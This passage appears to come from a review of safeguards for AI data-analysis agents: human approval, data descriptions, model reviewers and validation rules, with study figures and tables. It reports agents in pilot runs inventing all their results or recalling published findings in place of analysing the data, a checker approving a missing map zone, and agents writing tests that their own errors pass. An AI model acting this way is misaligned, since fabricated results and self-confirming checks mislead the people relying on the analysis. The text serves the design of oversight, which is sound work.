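Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as teams without it, possibly because they relied on its account of the code. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

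The games took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the errors were in code that people had written. Agents have since become much better at reproducing results, so the last row of the table is out of date. It is less clear whether a better assistant would also make people more careful. Human work often contains errors too. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project that found coding errors in a quarter of the economics and political science papers it reproduced.

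A third experiment suggests that human approval helps most when combined with other safeguards. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 200 research projects using health surveys and a historical population register. Half of the projects had two safeguards: a person had to approve the question, the research design and publication, and fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. Expert reviewers found a critical failure in 16% of the projects with these safeguards and 72% of those without them. A follow-up with 20 runs per version tested the two safeguards separately.

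| Safeguards | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Human approval only | 45% |
| Fixed data code only | 35% |
| Both | 20% |

The 16% figure makes the version with a person look better than it was, because projects that the person refused to publish did not count as failures, and the other version had nobody who could refuse. The experiment is also weak evidence about silent data errors, because the reviewers named data processing or execution as the main problem in only one failed project of each version. Most of the difference between the versions came from invented references, infeasible questions, weak designs and conclusions that did not fit the results.

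### Reviewing the data description first

A person can also review an agent's understanding of the data before the analysis begins. In *Walk Before You Run*, a 2026 workshop paper, Yuan, Ranka and colleagues had models describe the tables in a workbook, what the columns mean and the links between them. Someone who knows the records but can't program could correct such a description.

Yuan and colleagues compared models that had only the files, models that first wrote their own description, and models that received a description known to be correct. The correct description stood in for one that an expert had corrected; no expert took part. Models given the correct description usually produced the best results.

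| Model and task | Files only | Own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, repairing a financial model | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, assigning vehicles to depots | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigning vehicles to depots | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

When given the correct description, Gemini sent some vehicles to the wrong depot and carried the mistake into the next question. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing a description may force a model to inspect the tables more closely than being given one does.

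The experiment does not show how well real experts would do. Claude's own description of the depot workbook contained one link between tables, while the correct description had five. An expert would have had to notice that four links were missing, and Virk and Liu's participants tended to miss omissions.

### What model reviewers find

Models have trouble with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using several systems helps. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when an analyst combines the results of several systems.

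A model reviewer's overall verdict is hard to assess because experts disagree with one another. In a test for *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 AI-written analyses from a summary of its methods. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI reviewer matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40. Approving every analysis would have matched it on 31, because the majority found no major error in that many.

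A language model reviewing an analysis needs access to the data as well as the analyst's account. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to map a 5.5 km zone around proposed roads. The code reported that it had saved the image, and a checking model marked the step as correct, but the zone was missing from the map. When Qiu and colleagues used three general-purpose checkers to choose among repeated attempts at a task, none did better than a majority vote. They then trained a small checker that can run its own queries on the data. It outperformed a general model almost 60 times its size, though probably in part because of its special training. The review stage in Chen and Arifuzzaman's plan-run-verify-resolve procedure, which did not query the data, also added little.

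The reviewer in *AdaPRA* (2026) can read the analyst agent's files but not change them, and it can recompute the results in a separate workspace. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor the full record of each run, including the code and its output, because some agents in pilot runs had invented all their results and others had recalled a published finding instead of analysing the data.

### Who writes the rules, and what checking costs

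Automatic checks cost very little to run. On a set of 104 tasks, Yan and colleagues' system cost $1.16 in total, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR on the same model. Human checking is far more expensive, and Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals. It also takes time. At two minutes a pair, reviewing 300 links takes ten hours. An office could reasonably run the automatic checks on every analysis and save independent re-analysis for figures used to decide who gets paid.

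Knowing which rules to write is harder. Someone at the benefit office may know that 999 means "not known", or that everyone on a certain scheme has a job, and an agent can turn that knowledge into code. An agent that makes up its own rules may build its mistakes into them. If it wrongly filled blank earnings with zeros, it might then test that the earnings column has no blanks, and the test would pass. Rules also go out of date. In California, a test that only counties under the Voter's Choice Act mail a ballot to every voter would have been right in 2018 but wrong from 2020.

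Reviewers can also make the same mistake as the analyst if they take a definition from the same outdated manual or read the analyst's explanation before looking at the data. A reviewer who starts from "$18.9 million divided by 900 recipients" will find that the division is correct, whereas one who starts from the benefit file will first ask what happened to the other 100 recipients. It therefore helps to give reviewers the question and the raw files first, and to have them write down how many records they expect before they see the analyst's code.
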